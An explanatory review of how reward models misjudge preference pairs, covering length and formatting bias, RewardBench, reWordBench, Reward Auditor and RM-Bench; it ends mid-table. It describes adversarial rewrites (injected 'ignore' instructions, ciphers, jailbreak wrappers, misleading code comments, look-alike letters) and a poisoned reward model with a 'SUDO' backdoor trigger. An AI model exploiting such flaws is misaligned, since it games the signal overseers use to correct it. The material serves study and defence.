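# How reward models fail on adversarial and hard preference pairs, and what training changes

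## Reward models, preference pairs and what makes a pair hard

A reward model scores answers to a prompt. Developers train it to imitate human judgment, then use its scores when asking people would be too slow or too expensive. The answers usually come from a language model, and developers mainly use the scores to improve that model.

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People first compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Then they take the language model they want to improve (the policy, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning), let it answer prompts, score each answer with the reward model, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of an online course on the method, writes the objective as

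J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and r is the reward model's score. The second term measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that movement.

A reward model is also useful without further training of the policy. In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. A flaw in the reward model leads to individual bad picks in best-of-N selection, but in RLHF the policy learns to produce whatever the flaw rewards.

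### From pairs to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. In Lambert's example, the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. The chosen answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer attributes the color to the way light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". The pair is easy because the answers are nearly the same length and differ only in content.

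Turning such comparisons into scores takes a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r turns this into a function of the difference between two scores. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, works through the derivation. For a reward model, the difference that counts is the reward margin:

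m = r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

loss = −ln σ(m)

The last line is the Bradley-Terry loss, and training lowers its average over all the pairs. At a margin of 0, the model scores both answers equally, so the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.127 at −2, where the model is confidently wrong. The loss is also about seven times as steep at −2 as at 2, so a confidently wrong pair has a much stronger effect on the model's parameters than an equally confident right one. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

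Evaluation uses pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. Only the sign of the margin between the two scores matters, and a margin of 0.01 counts as much as a margin of 5.

The usual reward model is a scalar one, a language model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the last token and outputs one number. A generative reward model writes an evaluation and then gives its verdict, often just the name of the better answer. It need not produce a margin, but its pairwise accuracy can still be measured. In the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) credit generative models with more legible judgments and better generalisation to unfamiliar data. Lambert places them behind scalar models on reward-model benchmarks. Both claims can be true, since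 the benchmarks may not include the unfamiliar data. One widely used prompt for generative judges includes the line "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation", which suggests that length can bias both kinds of model.

### Where surface bias comes from

A surface feature is a property of an answer that can change while the content stays the same, such as length, Markdown formatting or tone. Many are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tracks five of them: the number of characters, paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold markers, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt.

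Length is the feature researchers have studied most. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) checked how often the longer answer was the chosen one in three open preference datasets. They then trained a scalar reward model on each dataset, measured how closely its scores tracked length among eight answers to the same prompt, and used it for RLHF.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Longer answer is the chosen one | Reward model's pairwise accuracy | Correlation of length and score | Mean answer length before and after RLHF (tokens) |
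|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (question answering) | human annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack (technical questions) | upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD (dialogue) | synthetic | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The preference data tilts only mildly toward longer responses, but the trained reward models' scores correlate strongly with length. WebGPT has the weakest tilt but the strongest correlation, and its reward model is also the least accurate. That model may have relied on length because it could learn little else from those pairs.

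RLHF then passes the length bias to the policy. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the reward gain on WebGPT remained. They also replaced the learned reward model with a reward based only on hitting a target length. The resulting policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were language models, which may also have a length bias, so these results may somewhat overstate how well the length-only reward works.

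Reward models show a similar preference for list formatting, but human raters share it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, which underlies many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair used list-style structure, that answer was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. They then rewrote answers to exaggerate a single feature, for example by expanding a ten-word sentence on the benefits of exercise to 41 words that made much the same three points. Over five features (length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness), the amount of the feature correlated at +0.36 with the choices of reward models trained on Skywork and at −0.12 with those of human raters on the same pairs. The human sample was small, with 100 pairs per feature and three raters each. Lists were the exception,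 as the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vagueness.

Language models prompted as judges showed a similar weakness. They picked the more flattering version roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people split about evenly.

Why would a training procedure turn a mild tilt into a firm habit? A small calculation shows most of it. Take a set of pairs in which nothing the model can detect separates the answers except length, and suppose the longer one is the chosen answer 60% of the time. The only useful thing the model can learn is a bonus d for being longer. Its average loss is then

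L(d) = −0.6 · ln σ(d) − 0.4 · ln σ(−d)

The slope of this function is σ(d) − 0.6, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, which gives d = ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5 = 0.405. The loss there is 0.673, compared with 0.693 for a model that ignores length. This reduction is small, but it is available on every such pair, so training favors learning the shortcut. The same calculation on the real figures gives a bonus of 0.23 for WebGPT's 55.7%, 0.54 for RLCD's 63.1% and 0.64 for the list-formatted answers in Skywork.

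A bonus of 0.405 for the longer answer accurately represents a 60% chance that it is preferred. But best-of-N picks the highest score, and pairwise accuracy depends only on the sign of the score difference. When nothing else separates two answers, the longer one therefore wins every time, even though the data favor it only 60% of the time. This happens even without overfitting. Real models may well also learn a larger bonus than the data justify, which would add to the problem but isn't necessary for it.

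Length can be a legitimate cue, because a longer answer may hold more information and people may want it for that reason. *One Bias After Another* (2026) therefore sets a narrower target than neutrality to length. With the correctness of the answer held fixed, extra words alone should not move the score enough to put a wrong answer ahead. The problem may also have eased since 2023, though it hasn't gone. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic training set, tested its reward model on 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The answers the model chose were on average only 7.5% longer than the rejected ones, and the longest of the five won 30.8% of the time, where chance would give 20%. Length correlated with score at 0.31 across all the prompts pooled together. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation within each prompt, so their 0.72 is not directly comparable.

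### Two ways a pair can be hard

Some pairs are hard because the difference in quality is subtle. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, argue that this is common because annotators weigh helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity all at once, both answers are often partly right, and the label records only which one won. They trained ten language models on a well-known Anthropic preference dataset. With text alone, none reached 0.74 on ROC-AUC, a measure of ranking quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding four hand-made features raised the best result to 0.84, but one of them was answer length, so part of the gain may come from the length shortcut.

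Other pairs are hard because the worse answer is longer, tidier or more confident, even though the quality gap may be plain to a careful reader. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects natural cases from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. It keeps the pairs in which the losing answer is at least 1.3 times as long as the winner and uses at least as much Markdown. The RM-Bench benchmark constructs such cases by giving the wrong answer the better style in its hard pairs. A pair is adversarial when somebody builds or searches for it to make a reward model misjudge it.

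Accuracy distinguishes a reward model that cannot detect a subtle difference from one that follows a misleading cue. The first chooses more or less at random and scores near 50%, while the second is systematically wrong and can score well below 50%. The second result is worse but easier to diagnose, because it means the model has learned a specific cue.

The two difficulties also compound. Suppose for simplicity that a score is just a quality signal plus the length bonus of 0.405 from above. If the better answer leads by 2 points on quality, it wins by about 1.6 even when it is shorter. If it leads by only 0.3, it wins by 0.705 when it is longer and loses by 0.105 when it is shorter. The length bonus therefore changes the outcome only when the quality signal is weak, so a reward model can do well on an ordinary test set and still have a bias that shows up only on close pairs.

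Singhal and colleagues found signs of both difficulties during training. They tracked each training pair's reward margin across passes over the data. Most margins stayed near zero throughout, so the models never learned to separate those pairs. In the overwhelming majority of pairs that the models got confidently wrong, the longer answer was the rejected one.

### What a developer can change

The training signal is all the information about what is right that the reward model receives during training. It has several parts that a developer can change separately, and the 60:40 example illustrates most of them. In that example, the longer answer is the chosen one in 60 of 100 pairs.

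Adding 20 pairs in which the longer answer loses would balance the count at 60 against 60 and reduce the best length bonus to zero. The new pairs can be ones that a trained reward model has ranked wrongly, or edited copies of existing answers. Counting each of the 40 minority pairs one and a half times would also balance the sum, without any new text. Correcting labels can help too. If ten of the 60 votes for the longer answer were careless mistakes, correcting them would leave 50 against 50.

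Developers can also change the loss. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a term from the difference between the two responses' scores. The term grew with the strength of the annotators' preference, so the model had to learn a larger score gap when one response was clearly better. Lambert notes that Meta dropped the term for Llama 3 because the improvements had shrunk at larger scale. Developers can also train generative reward models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for choosing the correct response alone or for their reasoning as well.

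Singhal and colleagues tried the simplest fix, which was to delete surplus pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length gap. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62. Adding pairs worked better. They paired each prompt's rejected answer with an answer to a different prompt and labelled the on-topic answer as chosen. Accuracy held or rose on all three datasets, and the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.43. The added pairs trained the model on whether an answer addresses the question, without targeting length.

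## reWordBench: rewriting RewardBench pairs without changing their meaning

Since 2024, developers have mostly compared reward models on RewardBench (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), a test set of 2,985 preference pairs with checked labels. It has four sections: ordinary chat (358 pairs), Chat Hard (456), safety (740), and reasoning in math and code (1,431). It measures pairwise accuracy.

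Chat Hard holds the difficult conversations. Of its 456 pairs, 419 come from LLMBar, an older benchmark that tests language models prompted as judges. One hundred of these are natural, meaning that they come from existing preference data. The other 319, about 70% of Chat Hard, are adversarial, meaning that somebody built them to mislead a judge. The remaining 37 pairs in Chat Hard come from MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with rated answers, and each matches an answer rated 7 or 8 against one rated 5 or 6.

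Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, made the largest adversarial set, with 134 pairs, as follows:

1. Pick an instruction from an existing dataset, then find the most similar instruction in that dataset that still asks for something different.
2. Have a weak model (an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B) answer the first instruction. Its answer becomes the chosen one.
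3. Take the dataset's own answer to the second instruction, which a stronger model or a person wrote, as the rejected one. It tends to read better, but it answers the wrong request.
4. Show the pair to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders, which gives eight verdicts, and drop the pair if most of them are right.
5. Read every remaining pair, and fix or discard any that has no clearly better answer.

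GPT-4 wrote the second instruction for another 92 pairs and directly wrote a polished but unhelpful answer for 47, and 46 pairs were made by hand. Expert annotators agreed with each other on 94% of LLMBar pairs, compared with 63% and 66% in two earlier datasets, so wrong labels can't explain much of a low score.

Early reward models did badly on these pairs. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat and 91% on the natural LLMBar pairs, but only 31.3% on the set of 134 pairs. This is partly because the fourth step keeps only pairs that fooled ChatGPT, so a reward model with similar weaknesses will tend to score below 50%.

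### Why high scores became weak evidence

By 2025 the best open reward models scored between 93% and 95% on RewardBench overall. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared 31 leading open models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. They found that an increase from about 80% to over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably come with higher scores on the other benchmarks. One model with 93.1% on RewardBench got 64.7% on RM-Bench, while another with 89.0% got 71.3%. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that models score about 20 points lower on average on *RewardBench 2*, their harder successor to RewardBench.

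The 20 best models on the leaderboard also represent far fewer than 20 independent successes, because 16 of them used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data.

RewardBench also contains shortcuts. In all 447 math pairs, the chosen answer gives its result in a LaTeX box and the rejected answer gives it under a Markdown "Answer" heading, so a reward model could get every pair right without checking any math.

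### Twenty-eight rewrites

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of overfitting by rewriting RewardBench pairs so that the better answer stays better, then checking whether the reward model still ranks it first. One example asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen answer names dolphin and shark, while the rejected answer lists sharks, whales and dolphins, one more than requested.

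The 28 rewrites fall into three families:

- **Controlled (9 rewrites).** Fixed templates wrap the text or add to it. One of them puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers.
- **Naturalistic (10).** These imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, speech recognition errors and rewording. Under paraphrase, the ocean prompt becomes "Identify two species of animals that inhabit the sea", and a language model rewords both answers too.
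- **Domain-targeted (9).** These apply only to code, math or safety pairs. One of them swaps the two answer formats in the math pairs, so that the wrong answer gets the LaTeX box.

Putting ten quotation marks around both answers makes them uglier, so lower scores would be fair, but the marks should lower both scores equally. Wu and colleagues therefore require only that if r(x, chosen) > r(x, rejected) before the rewrite, the same should hold afterwards.

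Some rewrites change the two answers in different ways, so they need a separate argument that the preference still holds. One appends the buggy program to the correct one, and the correct program to the buggy one. Every Python program in the set ends in a return statement, so the added code never runs and the correct answer stays correct.

Wu and colleagues tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven were scalar reward models with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three were generative models with 8 or 70 billion. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the ten for some of the rewrites.

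| Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Models below 50% after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks around prompt and answers | 71–95% | 74–95% | 0 |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 75–92% | 66–90% | 0 |
| Chosen answer pasted above the prompt, with an order to ignore it | 71–95% | 44–87% | 1 |
| Prompt in a simple cipher (Rot-13) | 71–95% | 28–86% | 1 |
| Math answer formats swapped | 55–98% | 53–95% | 0 |
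| Comment "bad" after each line of both programs | 70–99% | 60–99% | 0 |
| Comment "bad" on the correct program, "good" on the buggy one | 70–99% | 10–63% | 8 |
| Other program appended after the return statement | 70–99% | 13–81% | 7 |
| Third of four jailbreak prompts around a harmful request | 82–93% | 12–90% | 3 |

When both programs carry the comment "bad", most models rank them nearly as well as before, so the comments alone do little harm. When the comments differ, eight of ten models prefer the buggy program more often than not. These models follow the misleading comments even on code they ranked correctly when the comments matched.

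Appending the programs leaves both answers with the same two programs in opposite order. An accuracy of 13% means the model usually prefers the answer that ends with the correct program, which suggests its score depends mostly on what comes last.

One rewrite replaces Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look identical but have different character codes. A reader can't see the change, yet the accuracy of at least eight of the ten models fell to between 51% and 63%, close to guessing.

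Ordinary paraphrase lowered most models' scores by 8 to 16 points. Neither size nor writing out a judgment first reliably protected a model. On the third jailbreak prompt, one generative model with 70 billion parameters fell from 91% to 12%, while another of the same size fell from 92% to 89%. The scalar model that led before rewriting lost its lead under 18 of the 28 rewrites, so RewardBench may misrank models as well as overstate their scores.

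### Does the better answer stay better?

A drop in accuracy shows an error by the reward model only if the preference label is still correct after the rewrite. It almost certainly is for the quotation marks and the look-alike letters. The comments are more debatable, because a correct program with comments that describe its lines as bad is a slightly worse answer, though still better than one that doesn't work. In the cipher tests, the printed template for a second cipher wrongly describes the shift as 13 places, when the cipher moves each letter two places.

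The naturalistic rewrites are the least certain to keep the original meaning, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these rewrites may not preserve it perfectly. For three of them (word deletion, translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back), they required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old text and the new one. This measures how close a sentence encoder places the two texts, with a maximum of 1. For paraphrases, they instructed Llama-3-70B to keep the meaning exactly the same. They also mention small-scale manual checks but give no figures.

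Checking that each rewritten text is similar to the original doesn't guarantee that the pair's ranking still holds. In the ocean example, deleting the word "two" from the prompt barely changes the sentence, but it removes the only flaw in the rejected answer. This is a particular risk in Chat Hard, where many pairs depend on a small difference between two instructions. Word deletion lowered accuracy by at most 4 points, so it must invalidate labels fairly rarely. The drop from paraphrasing was 8 to 16 points, too large to support the same conclusion, and some of it may come from pairs whose labels no longer hold. Human labels on a sample of the rewritten pairs would show how common this is.

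### Training paraphrases to score alike

Wu and colleagues then changed the training loss. Their dataset, HelpSteer2, consists of graded answers, so they fit the grade s directly with a squared error in place of the Bradley-Terry loss. They had Llama-3-70B paraphrase each answer y into a new version y′ and added a term that penalizes any gap between the two scores:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

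They set α, the strength of the term, to 10. For comparison they also trained a model on the paraphrases as ordinary extra data:

loss = (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)²

Suppose the grade is 3, and the model scores the answer 3.4 and its paraphrase 2.6. The extra-data loss is 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, the same as if the model scored both versions 3.4. With the paraphrase term, the loss is 0.16 + 10 × 0.64 = 6.56 for the inconsistent scores and 0.16 for the consistent ones. The paraphrase term therefore penalizes inconsistency heavily, while the extra-data loss penalizes consistent and inconsistent errors of the same size equally.

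Here is pairwise accuracy on the original pairs, then on the rewritten ones, averaged over the rewrites:

| Section | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 93.0% → 80.8% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 54.1% | 67.5% → 54.6% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 79.8% → 72.6% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 85.2% → 67.0% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

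On Chat Hard, the drop in accuracy after rewriting shrinks from 16.6 points to 8.7. More than half of that improvement comes from the new model scoring 4.2 points lower on the original pairs. It scores 3.6 points higher on the rewritten ones. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy on rewritten pairs is the better guide to quality, since the original scores may reflect overfitting. By that measure, the new model improves on Chat Hard but gets 2.2 points worse on safety. They attribute the safety loss to HelpSteer2, which has no explicit safety examples.

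The term also helps with rewrites that look nothing like a paraphrase. For all the other rewrites together, the drop on Chat Hard fell from 17.1 to 8.9 points. Pasting the chosen answer above the prompt did less and less damage as α increased. (The developers of CROME, a later method that trains on edited pairs, also used reWordBench as a test.)

Training reduced the drop under paraphrase from 5.0 to 1.4 points on ordinary chat, but only from 6.6 to 6.4 on Chat Hard. One possible reason is that training paraphrased only the answers, while the test also paraphrases the prompt. Another is that some paraphrased Chat Hard pairs have lost the detail that made one answer better, which training could not fix.

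Wu and colleagues also tested whether the more consistent reward model leads to better answers. They used it for best-of-64 selection and for a variant that fine-tunes the language model on the selected answers. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, the resulting answers beat those from the standard reward model in up to 59% of comparisons. Because such judges may favor longer answers, the team repeated the comparison on answers whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The win rates were 58% and 57% for selection and 52% for fine-tuning, on samples of 100 to 250 comparisons. The gain for selection is modest, and the fine-tuning result is too close to 50% to count as a gain.

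### Measuring lost confidence

Pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the reward margin. If a rewrite shrinks the margin from 3 to 0.1, accuracy stays the same, even though the probability that the model assigns to the chosen answer falls from 95% to 52%. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) introduces a statistical test for this kind of drop.

Zang and colleagues compute how much the probability σ(m) for each pair changes after a rewrite. The average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences gives an effect size. To judge whether the drop could be due to chance, they randomly flip the signs of the differences B times and count the times, c, that the sign-flipped data give a test statistic at least as large as the real one. The p-value is (c + 1) / (B + 1). This test doesn't assume that the differences are normally distributed, which they often aren't. Because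 testing ten rewrites per model raises the chance of a false positive, they also adjust the significance thresholds to limit the share of false discoveries.

Five of the rewrites add noise to the prompt, such as typos or a stray web link. The other five change the answers through synonyms, extra length, Markdown, translation, or translation combined with length and Markdown. On the chat pairs of RM-Bench, Zang and colleagues judged that 21 of 26 reward models failed the test. Translation and synonyms did the most harm, with effect sizes of up to 0.74 and 0.45 respectively. Results on math and code changed much less.

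reWordBench then trained policies with ten reward models, five with low risk on this measure and five with high risk. For each reward model, it trained one policy under normal conditions and one on prompts and answers with the same kinds of noise, and GPT-4o judged which policy was better. The noisy policy tended to do worse when the reward model's risk was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.881. The correlation for the plain change in accuracy was only −0.261 and not significant. This is good evidence for looking at confidence, but it rests on ten reward models, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to inflate a correlation.

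The measure is also stricter than checking whether the reward model still ranks the two answers in the same order. Translating both answers into a language the user didn't write in makes them less useful, so a smaller gap between their scores may be reasonable. Wu and colleagues' test allows for this because it requires only that the better answer still score higher, but Reward Auditor counts the smaller gap as a failure.

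### Searching for the rewrite that flips the verdict

Unlike the two tests so far, which apply the same rewrites to every model, *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a search tailored to each model. The search starts from pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and finds the five tokens in each answer that the score is most sensitive to. GPT-4o then rewords the text at those points, with instructions to keep the meaning. The search repeats this up to 15 times and stops once the model's ranking flips.

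A simpler attack appends a warning to the better answer and an endorsement to the worse one. reWordBench also tests a reward model in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor for research in 2023 by poisoning 10% of its training data. The word "SUDO" in the prompt triggers the backdoor.

On pairs from an Anthropic harmlessness dataset, the paraphrase search flipped 41% and 38% of the correct rankings of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models, and the added phrases flipped 36% and 33%. On questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the paraphrase search flipped 63% and 64%, and the added phrases flipped 85% and 72%. The backdoor flipped over 90% on both datasets.

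These figures probably overstate how often a harmless rewording reverses a sound judgment. Before rewording, the two models ranked only about 62% and 64% of the Anthropic pairs correctly, and 28% of the TruthfulQA pairs, so many of the correct rankings may have been narrow. The search also favors flawed rewrites. If GPT-4o occasionally weakens the better answer, that version is more likely to flip the order and end the search, and the only safeguard on meaning is the instruction to GPT-4o. The added phrases raise a similar doubt, because a person might also trust an answer less if it ends by warning that it may be harmful.

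The study's main contribution is its analysis of the reward models' internal activations. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents these activations as a small number of active features from a dictionary of 16,384. For each pair, a small classifier used the differences between the two answers' features to predict whether the pair was an original or a successful attack. For paraphrases against the Llama-based Skywork model, it was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 50.9% for the same classifier on the raw activations. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when Claude wrote the paraphrases instead of GPT-4o, so the classifier had partly learned patterns specific to GPT-4o's writing.

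The researchers used the same features for two repairs that leave the reward model unchanged. Feature steering suppresses the 200 features that the attacks raise most. Residual correction trains a small add-on that adjusts the score. Its loss is designed to restore the correct order on attacked pairs and penalizes any adjustment on clean ones. Since the test uses only successful attacks, accuracy on attacked pairs is 0% before either repair.

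For the Llama-based Skywork model on the Anthropic data, residual correction recovered 81.3% of the pairs with added phrases and kept 96.1% of the clean pairs correct. The model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 87.0% to 86.4%. When the added phrases were not in its training data, residual correction recovered 68.7% of the pairs. Feature steering worked best against the backdoor, recovering 95.1% of the pairs, compared with 21.3% for residual correction.

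Paraphrase was much harder to repair. On the same Skywork model, residual correction recovered 20.5% of the flipped pairs. Steering recovered 29.5% but also broke about 14% of the clean pairs. A control on the backdoored model makes steering look even weaker, since suppressing 200 random features recovered 34.8% of the paraphrased pairs, compared with 35.4% for the 200 features the method selected.

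## RM-Bench: pairs in which the wrong answer has the better style

RewardBench mostly pairs an answer from a strong language model with one from a weaker model, so a reward model can do well by recognizing how strong models write. reWordBench rewrites those pairs but keeps the underlying answers. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) uses new pairs to remove this shortcut. In most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the right answer and the wrong one, and every answer comes in three styles. The same mistake can therefore appear in an answer that is less polished than the right one, equally polished, or more polished. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents a human-labelled preference dataset, recommends RM-Bench as a replacement for RewardBench, partly because one strong model writes the chat answers.

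One of their examples concerns Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum physics. The correct answer explains in one sentence that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, since it is both alive and dead until someone looks. The wrong answer has "entanglement", which is about linked particles, in place of "superposition". A third answer keeps this error and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. A scalar reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them as follows:

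| Answer | Reward |
|---|---|
| Correct sentence | 4.48 |
| Same sentence with the wrong word | 4.47 |
| Wrong sentence with an extra clause | 4.66 |

The factual error lowers the score by 0.01 points, and the extra clause raises it by 0.19. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short wrong answer and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one.

### Where the wrong answers come from

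The benchmark covers chat, code, math and safety. For chat, Liu and colleagues started from AlpacaEval, a test set of everyday requests, and removed 286 prompts that don't depend on facts about the world, such as "How are you feeling today?". GPT-4o answered the remaining 519. To get wrong answers, they gave GPT-4o a long prompt with 23 worked examples of corrupting a sentence. One example adds an invented third ligament to a sentence about the two cruciate ligaments in the knee. Human annotators then checked that the original answer was correct and that the corrupted one contained the error. The benchmark excludes prompts that failed either check.

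That left 183 chat items according to the paper's description of the procedure, but 129 according to a summary table. The published results are more likely based on 183, because the chat accuracies are fractions of 549 (3 × 183) and don't fit 387 (3 × 129).

The wrong answers in code and math are mistakes GPT-4o made by itself. Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each prompt and checked them with unit tests for code and reference answers for math. They kept one correct and one incorrect answer per prompt, and dropped prompts on which the answers were all correct or all incorrect. This gave 228 code items and 529 math items.

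One code prompt asks for a function that rounds to the nearest integer and rounds halves away from zero, so 14.5 should become 15. The wrong answer uses Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number and returns 14. The longer versions of this answer include the false claim that it rounds halves away from zero. The code is short, tidy and almost right, so a reward model has to have learned how Python rounds halves to detect the error.

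In 157 of the 441 safety items, the prompt sounds alarming but is harmless, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game. The right answer helps, and the wrong one is a refusal that GPT-4o wrote under instructions to be overcautious. In the other 284, the prompt is harmful and the right answer is a refusal. GPT-4o wrote these refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers, so the two answers in each of these pairs come from different models. The safety pairs are also much less subtle than the others, since a refusal looks very different from an answer that complies.

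### Three styles and nine comparisons

GPT-4o tends to write detailed answers with Markdown formatting, so Liu and colleagues used its original answers as the most polished style. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown without changing the content to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarize that version to make a concise one. The table shows each version's average length in tokens.

| Domain | Right answer: concise / detailed / with Markdown | Wrong answer: concise / detailed / with Markdown |
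|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 351 / 423 | 40 / 406 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 172 / 385 | 29 / 183 / 438 |
| Math | 319 / 500 / 720 | 321 / 504 / 720 |
| Code | 503 / 628 / 664 | 488 / 623 / 658 |

The styles differ far more in some domains than in others. In chat, a detailed answer is about nine times as long as a concise one, while in code it is only 25% longer.

Every right answer then meets every wrong answer to the same prompt, in all three styles, which makes nine comparisons per item. Each comparison belongs to one of three groups:

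| | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right answer concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Right answer detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Right answer with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average over the three cells in which the right answer has the richer style, Normal accuracy is the average over the three in which the styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average over the three in which the wrong answer has the richer style. The overall score is the average of these three accuracies, which equals the average over all nine cells. All nine cells contain the same items with the same errors, so a gap between Easy and Hard must come from how the answers are presented.

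The versions differ a little in content as well as style, though. In the Schrödinger example, the Markdown version of the right answer describes the radioactive atom, the Geiger counter, the hammer and the poison, and the plain-text version leaves them out. Safety answers lose more than half their tokens when GPT-4o removes the Markdown, which is probably more than headings and asterisks account for. So the richer version often contains more information, and it is fair for a reward model to score it somewhat higher.

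The Normal pairs aren't perfectly neutral either. In chat, the wrong answers in both detailed styles average about 16% longer than the right ones, so a reward model with a length bias loses a little accuracy on these pairs. Liu and colleagues also don't describe rechecking the answers after rewriting them, so a summary may occasionally have dropped the one sentence that made an answer wrong.

### The 2024 results

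Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score, 70.1%. Its accuracy by domain was:

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Math | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, harmless prompts | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
| Safety, harmful prompts | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Overall | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

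The overall Hard score of 46.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, combines near-perfect safety scores with very poor scores in chat, math and code. Hard accuracy in those three domains averages 31%, so the model picked the wrong answer more than two times in three when that answer had the richer style.

Code was difficult even without a style conflict. No model in the study got more than 61% of the code pairs right when the styles matched.

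Nemotron-340B-Reward, with 340 billion parameters, still scored only 56.1% on Hard. That was better than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower (69.5%). Style bias can also differ by domain within one model. Internlm2-20b-reward scored 50.7% on Hard overall but only 23.7% in chat, where its style bias was severe. In math it scored about the same on Hard (67.4%) as on Easy (64.9%), so it showed almost no style bias there.

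A Skywork model of the same size surpassed these scores in 2025, reaching 86.5% on Hard. Liu and colleagues also report a moderate correlation between RM-Bench scores and the quality of policies trained with the reward models.

### Why Hard accuracy needs Normal and Easy beside it

A low Hard score can mean that a reward model favors rich style, that it struggles to tell right from wrong, or both. An illustration with invented numbers shows how to separate the two. Suppose that the quality margin, meaning the part of the reward margin that comes from content, varies from pair to pair. It follows a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation 1. The answer with the richer style also gets a bonus b = 0.8. The reward model is right whenever the total is above zero, so

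Easy = Φ(μ + b)

Normal = Φ(μ)

Hard = Φ(μ − b)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Four versions of this reward model give the following accuracies:

| Illustration | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: μ = 0.5, b = 0.8 | 90% | 69% | 38% | 66% |
| No style bonus: μ = 0.5, b = 0 | 69% | 69% | 69% | 69% |
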